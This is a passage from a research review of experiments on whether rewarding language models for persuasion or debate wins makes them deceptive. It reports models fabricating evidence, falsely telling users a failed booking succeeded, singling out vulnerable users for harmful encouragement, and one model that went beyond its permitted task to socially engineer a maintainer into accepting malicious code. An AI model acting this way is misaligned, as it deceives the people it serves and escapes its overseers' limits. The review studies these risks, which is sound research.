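But false claims explain little of Llama's gain, so rewarding a model for persuasion doesn't always teach it mainly to lie. The share of its pitches with misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by about six. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the rest of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The model that flagged misleading pitches may have missed some, but it would have had to miss most of them to change this conclusion.

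The differences between this study and the Old Bailey experiment suggest that lying becomes important when the listener demands proof. Inventing evidence was a direct way to satisfy the stubborn juror, who wanted decisive proof. A shopper choosing between two descriptions of the same watch case doesn't ask for proof, so a truthful pitch can win on style. El and Zou also trained their models less, with a single pass over the preferred messages, and with longer training the models might have learned more uses for false claims.

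The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric rose again. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which could weaken the incentive to mislead.

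### Earlier experiments with approval

Earlier research examined a related reward, human approval of a model's answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about the booking but still discouraged users from taking the trip.

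The model also learned to treat users differently. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model identified these users from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour, while giving other users appropriate advice.

Nobody had told this model to persuade anyone, so its behaviour is closer than the house seller's to what propensity transfer would look like. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour spread between versions of the same task, and often to different tasks. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect it. But this model's reward came from users, while debate training rewards a model for a judge's verdict. A fixed judge gives the model no practice at distinguishing vulnerable people from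 others. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model can't easily target individual paid raters, because it usually knows nothing about them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgements. They trained one of their reward models on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. The language model they then trained with it became no more accurate at answering questions about stories, but it became more convincing when it was wrong. People who had the passage and three minutes to check an answer accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model invented evidence before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones could include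 plausible statistics.

A later check of the code casts doubt on how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the reward model was never given the story. The model in training was given only the story's opening, which was too short to settle the answer in about 87% of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward mainly by sounding right.

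When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer base model, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Instead, it increased from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer base model but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The team corrected only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They don't dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

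Their result weakens the claim that ordinary training from feedback makes models misleading, but the original experiment is still evidence of what can happen when a listener can't check the source. Wen and colleagues in effect rewarded a model for convincing such a listener, the reward model, and people then found the trained model's errors harder to catch. A user who asks about case law without access to the judgments is in a similar position to the reward model.

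Deception learned in one subject might also spread to unrelated ones. Wei and colleagues cite *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence for this, but most of that paper is about models fine-tuned to imitate insecure code, incorrect mathematics and mistaken medical advice. Hu and colleagues tested whether these models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for instance when asked to reassure customers about a product that contained harmful substances. A model trained on mistaken medical advice scored 38.0 on one of these honesty tests, against 55.1 for a model trained on correct advice. This supports the worry that teaching a debate critic to make false objections could damage its honesty elsewhere, although Hu and colleagues didn't reward these models for convincing anyone.

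The researchers came closer to rewarding persuasion in an experiment where simulated therapy clients rated conversations. Some of these clients had biased attitudes and could reward bad advice. Simple fine-tuning on the highest-rated conversations produced a model that was deceptive in 27.9% of test cases when no clients were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 28.8% when 20% were. The rate reached 36.5% only when every client was biased. This is some evidence that training on approval makes dishonesty spread, but it is much weaker than the evidence from training models to imitate wrong answers.

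### What an opponent would change

Wei and colleagues' results can't be used to estimate how often a debate-trained model would invent facts, because their prosecutor ran no risk of exposure. The juror trusted every exhibit, and no defence counsel could object. An opponent with the same evidence list could easily have challenged the confession in the case of the stolen bag. In Kenton and colleagues' comparison, the proposer faked the judge's approval when it trained without a critic but not when it trained with one, which suggests how much an opponent matters.

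An opponent makes less difference when the judge can't tell whose claim is true. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the critics invented quotations before the weakened judge even though the proposer could sometimes reply. The Old Bailey results are therefore more relevant to debates where the judge can't check the claims, and to roles that reward the model for attacking correct answers, than to a proposer whose algebra the judge can verify.

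Tactics carried over from one persuasive task to another, and they probably would from debate training too, but this finding doesn't predict whether the effect would be good or bad. Unpenalised prosecutors carried fabrication into house sales, while penalised ones carried some restraint. A debate-trained model might likewise carry over the proposer's care with evidence, the critic's false objections, or some of each. The consultancy experiments leave this open too, because their debaters and consultants were separately trained models.

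The Old Bailey cases could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train one prosecutor alone and another against a defence counsel who has the evidence list, then have both sell houses with no opponent. If the model trained against the defence counsel invented no more facts than the original model, its training would have protected buyers even without an opponent present. If it invented as many as the model trained alone, its honesty in court would have depended on the defence counsel's presence. Because both models would be told to sell, the experiment could not show whether either would try to persuade someone who had only asked for information.

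## Experiments with people as debate judges and as conversation partners

Most listeners in the training experiments were models, and a person might reject an argument that persuades a model. Experiments with people can test more directly whether a false argument becomes less persuasive when someone argues against it. In some, people judge a debate between two models, and in others they talk to a single persuader.

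### Judges who heard both sides

Carro, Mester and colleagues, who also ran the debates on moral dilemmas, tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed responses from 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

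Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance about whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues kept the groups that chose each statement roughly equal in size, so that they could count both the mistakes people corrected after a debate and the right answers they abandoned. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again.

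Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted but not trained to debate, wrote both sides of each debate. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde and the 1973 ban on supersonic flights over the United States. The other debater argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so participants had to decide which debater to believe.

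| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right answers after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| People who began right and switched to the wrong answer | 11% | 44% |
| People who began wrong and switched to the right answer | 35% | 41% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% and 68% | 57% and 73% |

Switching rates calculated from the reported numbers of changed answers show that consultants moved people away from right answers about as often as from wrong ones. When debate added an opponent, people corrected many mistakes and seldom gave up a right answer. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, although it didn't improve their accuracy.

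The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so random switching between answers could have moved it back towards 50% and produced part of its gain. But the debate judges abandoned right answers less readily than wrong ones, which random switching wouldn't explain. The experiment can't show whether they benefited from the rebuttals or just from seeing the case for the true answer. In Arnesen and colleagues' story debates, most of the benefit came from comparing two cases.

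Even after a debate, these judges were right far less often than Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could see which quotations were real. When one debater says Concorde flew and the other denies that such aircraft exist, a judge who has never heard of Concorde has no verified quotations to help decide between them.

Prior beliefs still mattered. Among people who had chosen the true general statement, accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70%. Among those who had chosen the false one, it rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues asked about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the question before the debate, a difference that could also be due to chance.

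### Adding more judges

Some of the largest gains came from combining verdicts. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency its members have. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

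3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.45 this gives 42.5%, and at p = 0.60 it gives 64.8%, so an individual gain of 15 points becomes a group gain of about 22. Voting can increase the benefit of a useful debate, but it would also increase the harm if a debate misled most judges. People who read the same debate may make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In the experiment where people talked in a chat room after reading the debate, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

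Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges, which is a concern because debate training usually relies on them. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this drop could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

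Some model judges also received prompts that gave them false general beliefs. With these prompts, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%, whereas consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. This is weak evidence about how models revise beliefs, because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if given good reasons.

In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority also gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time during discussion, but adopted one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. This gives some support to training debaters against varied judges, although the experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas.

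### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used topics on which people had stronger opinions. Participants with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from one AI adviser (consultancy) or two opposed ones (debate). Their accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points higher with debate.

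On the COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups' gains could also be due to chance. With a single adviser, the mainstream group was somewhat less accurate than the sceptics, while in debates the two groups were about equally accurate. Debate may therefore have helped the mainstream group mainly by protecting it from misleading advisers.

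The debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. This is reassuring about how an ordinary model argues when prompted to debate, but it doesn't show which tactics a model would come to prefer if it were rewarded for winning.

### One adviser and no opponent

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people consult the same adviser several times. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, prompted to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things.

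In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the condition. In the last conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. In the second experiment, 89% of people who received these wrong answers without feedback adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation, compared with 90% of those whose adviser had always been right. People had little confidence in their own answers to these questions, so some would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of switching by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence from 0 (a guess) to 1 (certainty). In their first experiment,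 where people were similarly unsure about the last questions, the average was 40%.

Feedback helped only partly. In the first experiment, the adviser still persuaded 61% of people who had just seen it be wrong all four times. Overall, 51% of people were right before the last conversation and 47% after it. As in Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, the adviser changed many answers without making people more accurate.

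The third experiment tested 420 people and ended with a question that each person had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer. When people received feedback, the adviser persuaded 67% of them if it had been right on earlier questions and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance.

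People rarely get this kind of feedback in ordinary use. Someone who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable may not find out for years, if ever. Trust in the adviser also started high, so a debate-trained model wouldn't need to build a good record before it could mislead people.

### When truth had an advantage

Whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones depended on how sure they already were. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's past record couldn't explain the difference between true and false answers, and estimated how often a model would persuade people at different levels of initial confidence.

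| Initial confidence | Model argues for the truth | Model argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The advantage of arguing for the truth grew from about 1 point to 17. Almost all of the increase came from people who were confidently right becoming harder to mislead. People who were confidently wrong were nearly as easy to correct as people who were wrong but less confident.

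This protects people only modestly, because they usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to knowledge, since in the initial survey 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who reported more expertise were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

Conversation seems to have helped people spot some weak arguments. In another condition, where the adviser gave only a one-line hint naming its answer, true hints persuaded people no more often than false ones. In the early conversations without feedback, advisers persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 48% when arguing for a falsehood. Resisting false claims earlier did not make people more sceptical of the same adviser in the last conversation.

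The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, using questions on which people were mostly confident. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. For human persuaders, the figures were 65% and 33%. The advantage of arguing for the truth was statistically clear for humans and borderline for GPT-5, but the difference between the two advantages could be due to chance.

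If the difference is real, it may be because people are bad at defending what they believe is false. When human persuaders argued against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. Another possible explanation is that a skilled enough persuader can make almost any case sound convincing. Jones and colleagues connect this with Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

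Part of the truth advantage may have come from models conceding when they had to defend a falsehood. Across the experiments, they did so in 8% of these conversations, but conceded in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. Removing the few concessions from the pooled conversations reduced the overall truth advantage to just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never conceded, although it also had an easier set of questions to defend. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded too. A reward for winning could stop models from conceding, which would remove this protection against falsehoods even if they learned no new way to deceive.

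The transcripts also suggest that flattery may help a model persuade people, though a judge checking algebra would have little reason to reward it. When the model's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused people to agree.

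### Optimising models to change political opinions

Political questions often have no correct answer, so researchers have to measure persuasion and factual accuracy separately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared these participants' final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

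The researchers tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. The second method used a reward model trained to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

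The second method is a form of best-of-N, but it still shows that selecting for influence over real people can make a model's claims less accurate. The first method shows that training a model on persuasive examples doesn't always have this effect, though here the model learned little about persuading.

False claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across prompts, models changed opinions by about 0.3 points more for each extra factual claim they made. The inaccuracies may be a by-product of packing a conversation with information. The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment had a stronger reason to fabricate, because their juror demanded proof.

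The number of claims can't explain the whole gain either. The reward model added only about 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. Most of the gain presumably depended on which claims the selected replies made or how they presented them.

A model can also become more persuasive through training that outsiders can't inspect. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 changed opinions by 3.5 points more than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to show why. A before-and-after comparison of debate training therefore has to keep all other training the same.

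Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and other settings. The average change in opinion would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across the conditions they tested. The model would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

### Comparing the experiments

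None of these studies compares a model before and after debate training, so they can't show whether such training makes an assistant more or less honest. Their models argued because they were prompted to, and the reward model in the political study was trained on conversations with no opponent. The studies do show how vulnerable people are to persuasion and how much an opposing argument can help.

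The sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. Jones and colleagues measured the effect of the last conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so participants had plenty of room to move towards the adviser's position. In the political experiments, many people already leaned towards the model's position. The average change was 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 among all participants. People may also care less about their answer to a probability question than about their view on immigration, and so give it up more easily.

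Jones and colleagues paid participants nothing extra for accuracy, and they acknowledge that people might be more careful when they have something to lose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) added a test of real behaviour, in which persuaders asked people to donate money to Save the Children. This raises the stakes, but the decision to donate has no correct answer, so the test can't show whether people are better at rejecting falsehoods when their money is at risk.

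Debate judges and conversation partners also differed in what they knew about the persuader. A debate judge can see that each side is arguing for an assigned answer. Jones and colleagues described their persuader only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. In the fourth experiment, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised that it was an AI, but recognising this didn't tell them that it had been instructed to persuade them. Even participants in the first experiment who noticed that their adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

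Evidence is mixed on whether warning people that an AI intends to persuade them reduces its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a disclosure reduced a chatbot's influence on policy opinions in an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports no clear reduction when people learned that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief, but its estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a reduction of up to six points in an effect of about eleven. It might also be reasonable for people to respond differently in the two cases, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you is a good reason to discount a one-sided case about policy but a weaker reason to ignore facts that contradict a conspiracy theory.

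Removing facts and reasoned counterarguments from the conversation did weaken the effect in that study. People were responding largely to evidence, which is encouraging if the evidence is true, but a listener who knows little about the subject might not notice if a model had invented it.

Most of these experiments also measured people's beliefs immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in one experiment after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. A debate judge's error matters mainly when the verdict determines the reward, but a user can keep acting on a false belief long after the conversation ends.

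## Tests for persuasion that no one asked for

In most of the experiments with people, the models argued because a prompt told them to, but someone who asks an assistant to explain a pension scheme gives no such instruction. To learn whether debate training would affect that person, researchers need to measure how often models try to change people's minds unasked, and whether the training makes them do it more often. The measurement that comes closest to this began as a test of whether models obey instructions to persuade.

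### Counting attempts

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) tests for persuasion attempts with 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless facts and harmless opinions, such as the claim that freshly squeezed juice tastes better than bottled. The others are controversial positions, conspiracy theories, arguments for undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts, such as hitting strangers with a wrench.

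Kowal and colleagues instructed the model under test to persuade a user of the claim "as if your life depends on it". Another model played the user, whose initial belief in the claim was between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. An evaluator model classified each reply as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identified refusals. They limited conversations to three rounds because attempts to persuade became less common as longer conversations drifted off the subject. Their main results are for the first reply.

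The score is a yes or no because the evaluator couldn't reliably judge anything finer. When GPT-4o wrote messages at assigned strengths of persuasion, the evaluator picked the right strength 86% of the time on a two-point scale, 58% on a three-point scale and 2% on a hundred-point scale. So APE can detect that a model has started to persuade, but not that it has become more insistent.

It can be hard to judge even whether a message tries to persuade. The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages. For messages about harmless facts, however, the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately included rare borderline messages, which lowers that figure. But when a user doubts a fact and an assistant explains why it is true, there may be no clear line between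 explaining and persuading.

In 2025, most models complied on most topics. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful claims, although it refused every time a user asked directly for help with the same acts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for almost none of the harmful claims. They also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, where earlier versions had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of the harmful claims at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

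These scores depend heavily on whether the developer has taught the model to refuse. A model could refuse to recruit for terrorists and still press its opinions on someone who asked about mortgages. All the models in the 2025 study argued for harmless facts and opinions every time, so debate training could not raise that score, however much it changed the model.

### Removing the instruction

Chang and colleagues removed the instruction to persuade but kept the same claims and doubtful user, and still counted the model's attempts to persuade. Unlike the courtroom models, which were later assigned to sell houses and give nutrition advice, their model had no role that called for persuasion.

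The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, it tried to persuade the user of 91% of the harmless facts. Most people would want an assistant to do this when they doubt something true, so a high rate is not a fault in itself. The rates for conspiracy theories and harmful claims are more worrying, because the model shouldn't be arguing for them.

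The training data came from an earlier Anthropic study of persuasion, which had collected 1,294 arguments for 56 claims. Chang and colleagues dropped the 280 deceptive arguments and trained the model on the remaining 1,014 in three passes. Each example paired a claim, presented as a user's message, with an argument for it. The table gives the share of claims for which the model attempted persuasion after training, and how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

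| Kind of claim | Before | After | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% | 5% |
| Controversial positions | 78% | 77% | 87% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | far below 0.01% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 21% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 12% |

The fine-tuned model also tended to pick a side, while the original usually acknowledged several points of view. One simulated user objected to kidnapping and torturing someone's relative for extortion. The original model agreed. The fine-tuned model conceded that such acts are illegal and immoral, but called the user's view "deeply troubling" and suggested that the acts might sometimes be necessary to protect others. Its training data contained no harmful topics.

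Chang and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour without training it. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations as it writes, to push it towards a trait. They tried patterns for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and another derived from 36 pairs of APE replies with and without persuasion. The model took on the traits, but it attempted persuasion slightly more often on some kinds of claim and less often on others. Even the pattern derived from persuasive replies had no reliable effect. Unrequested persuasion in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on a single internal pattern that these methods can find, though other steering strengths might have worked better.

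Fine-tuning on a different set of examples, written to sound evil, had a much larger effect. Attempts at persuasion on plainly harmful claims rose from 0% to 82%, and attempts on harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. The content of the examples evidently mattered a lot. If it also does in debate training, practice at inventing false objections is a bigger worry than practice at arguing honestly for an answer.

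### How far the results can be trusted

The probabilities in the table assume one conversation for each of the 100 claims in a category. For all but the harmful claims, where the counts are too small for this approximation, they come from the standard comparison of two proportions,

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, p̄ is their average and n is 100. A z above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For conspiracy theories, z is 0.36/0.070, or about 5.2. For undermining human control, it is 0.08/0.064, or about 1.2. The 95% interval for that second change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 21, so the data fit anything from a slight improvement to a serious deterioration.

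This comparison treats the two sets of conversations as unrelated, but Chang and colleagues used the same claims before and after training. A paired comparison, which counts only the claims where the two models behaved differently, can be more sensitive. If ten claims about human control drew an attempt at persuasion only after training and two only before, the net rise of eight would pass the usual 5% threshold. If the counts were eleven and three, it would just miss. The published totals fit both cases. The rise for conspiracy theories passes easily, however the individual claims changed.

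Statistical significance here means only that this fine-tuned model differs from the original. Fine-tuning involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, and Chang and colleagues used a single random seed. Another run might have produced a rise of 20 points or 50. They also had no comparison model fine-tuned on balanced discussions of the same 56 claims, so it's hard to separate the effect of persuasive examples from the effect of any training to answer a claim with a short essay.

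Another limitation is that the scoring counts only attempts to persuade the user of the given claim, so a model that argued against the claim more often would score no higher. This could hide a change on controversial topics, where users would probably mind pressure in either direction.

The result does not apply directly to debate training, because this model learned by imitating finished arguments and received no reward for winning. Its training prompts also looked much like messages from ordinary users, whereas a debater's prompt describes the game and its judge. That difference can make it easier for a model to learn to argue only in debates, as Brown and colleagues' work on generalisation splitting suggests, so debate training may carry over less to conversations with users. But a long reinforcement learning run changes a model far more than this model's three passes over a thousand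 arguments, and it can reward tactics that no example contained.

### Persuasion in everyday answers

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, tested five released models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) without giving them any claim to argue about. They took 40 posts from four Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, then simulated conversations in which the user responded in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also checked all the replies, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques.

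It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies (99.96%) and in 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The difference is less alarming than it sounds because the definition of a technique is broad. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. In the paper's opening example, an assistant tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. Poungpeth and colleagues class this as social proof, though it could also be a kind and relevant thing to say.

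People used more appeals to negative emotion and more personal testimony than the models did, and only people made threats. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, much of what the models did was rational persuasion, while some of the human tactics were closer to manipulation. Part of the gap may come from length, because a long reply has room for more techniques than a short comment.

In its present form, the measure couldn't detect an increase from debate training, because a rate of 99.96% has almost no room to rise. Debate training could still change the mix of techniques. That mix already differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more evidence than average, and Qwen3 used more appeals to positive emotion. It also varied by subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health but only 19.6% of replies overall, so a comparison before and after training would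 have to use the same questions.

### What developers measure

Google DeepMind has run experiments on manipulation by a released model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one option.

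The model's covert goal was always to move the participant towards a particular choice. One version of its prompt told it to use manipulative tactics. The other left out that instruction and forbade it to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, the researchers checked the model's replies for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second.

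Akbulut and colleagues call this rate the model's propensity to manipulate, but both prompts gave the model a reason to persuade, so the rate does not measure propensity transfer. The 8.8% figure describes how a model behaves when it has a side to argue for, as a shop's chatbot does. No group talked to the model when it had no goal, so the study can't show how often such cues appear in ordinary advice.

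Using more manipulative cues did not make the model reliably more influential. On policy questions, the two prompts produced no significant difference in any outcome, including changes of opinion and willingness to sign a petition. People tended to change less in the model's favour when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These are exploratory correlations, since the researchers did not control which cues each person saw. The results still suggest that tests of debate-trained models should record tactics as well as success, because a model could become more manipulative without becoming more persuasive.

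Developers' safety reports mostly treat manipulation as something a malicious user might do with a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the framework tracks whether someone could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, keeps manipulation under misuse and assesses alignment separately. In two of OpenAI's earlier tests, as Kowal and colleagues describe them, a model has a persuasive task, which is to get another model to donate money in one test and to say a keyword in the other.

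Even these tests can be inconclusive. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error were too wide for the doubling to be statistically significant. They think a real increase is the more likely explanation, but establishing it would have required a larger sample.

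None of these tests covers the kind of unrequested persuasion seen in a 2026 incident. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted scope while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *Persuasion Undermining Control*, name Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a model that did this. Nobody had asked it to persuade anyone, but persuasion would have helped it finish the task. A model that gives balanced answers about pensions might still do something similar when it needs a person's cooperation to reach its goal.

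### Why released assistants can't settle the question

None of these studies reports testing a debate-trained model. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class by debate, but this was an experiment and is not evidence that Google used debate to train any Gemini model it released. The persuasive habits of current assistants could come from the text they were first trained on, human ratings that favour confident answers, or instructions in their prompts.

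If a developer announced a debate-trained assistant, comparing it with the previous version wouldn't isolate the effect of debate training, because new versions usually differ in many ways. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate of harmful attempts swung widely between successive releases of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend. In Gemini 3 Pro, changing only the reasoning setting moved the rate by about 65 points. If debate training had an effect the size of most of those in Chang and colleagues' table, it would be lost among swings that large.

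Evaluators also have little to compare a new assistant with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

### The missing experiment

A controlled experiment would take one starting model and treat four copies of it differently.

| Copy | What earns reward |
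|---|---|
| Debate | The judge's verdict after a critic has argued against the answer |
| Consultancy | The same judge's verdict with no critic |
| Ground truth | A match between the answer and an answer key |
| No further training | Nothing, since its weights stay as they were |

Comparing the consultancy and ground-truth copies would show the effect of rewarding approval instead of correctness. Comparing the debate and consultancy copies would show the effect of adding an opponent. The untrained copy serves as a baseline because any further training, even on an answer key, might change how a model talks to people.

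The consultant should choose its own answers, as the proposer does in the one-answer game. If it had to defend wrong answers half the time, the comparison with debate would mix the effects of two changes. The debate copy should play both proposer and critic with the same weights, because sharing weights could bring the critic's habits into the assistant. A fifth copy with a separately trained critic would test whether separating the roles prevents this.

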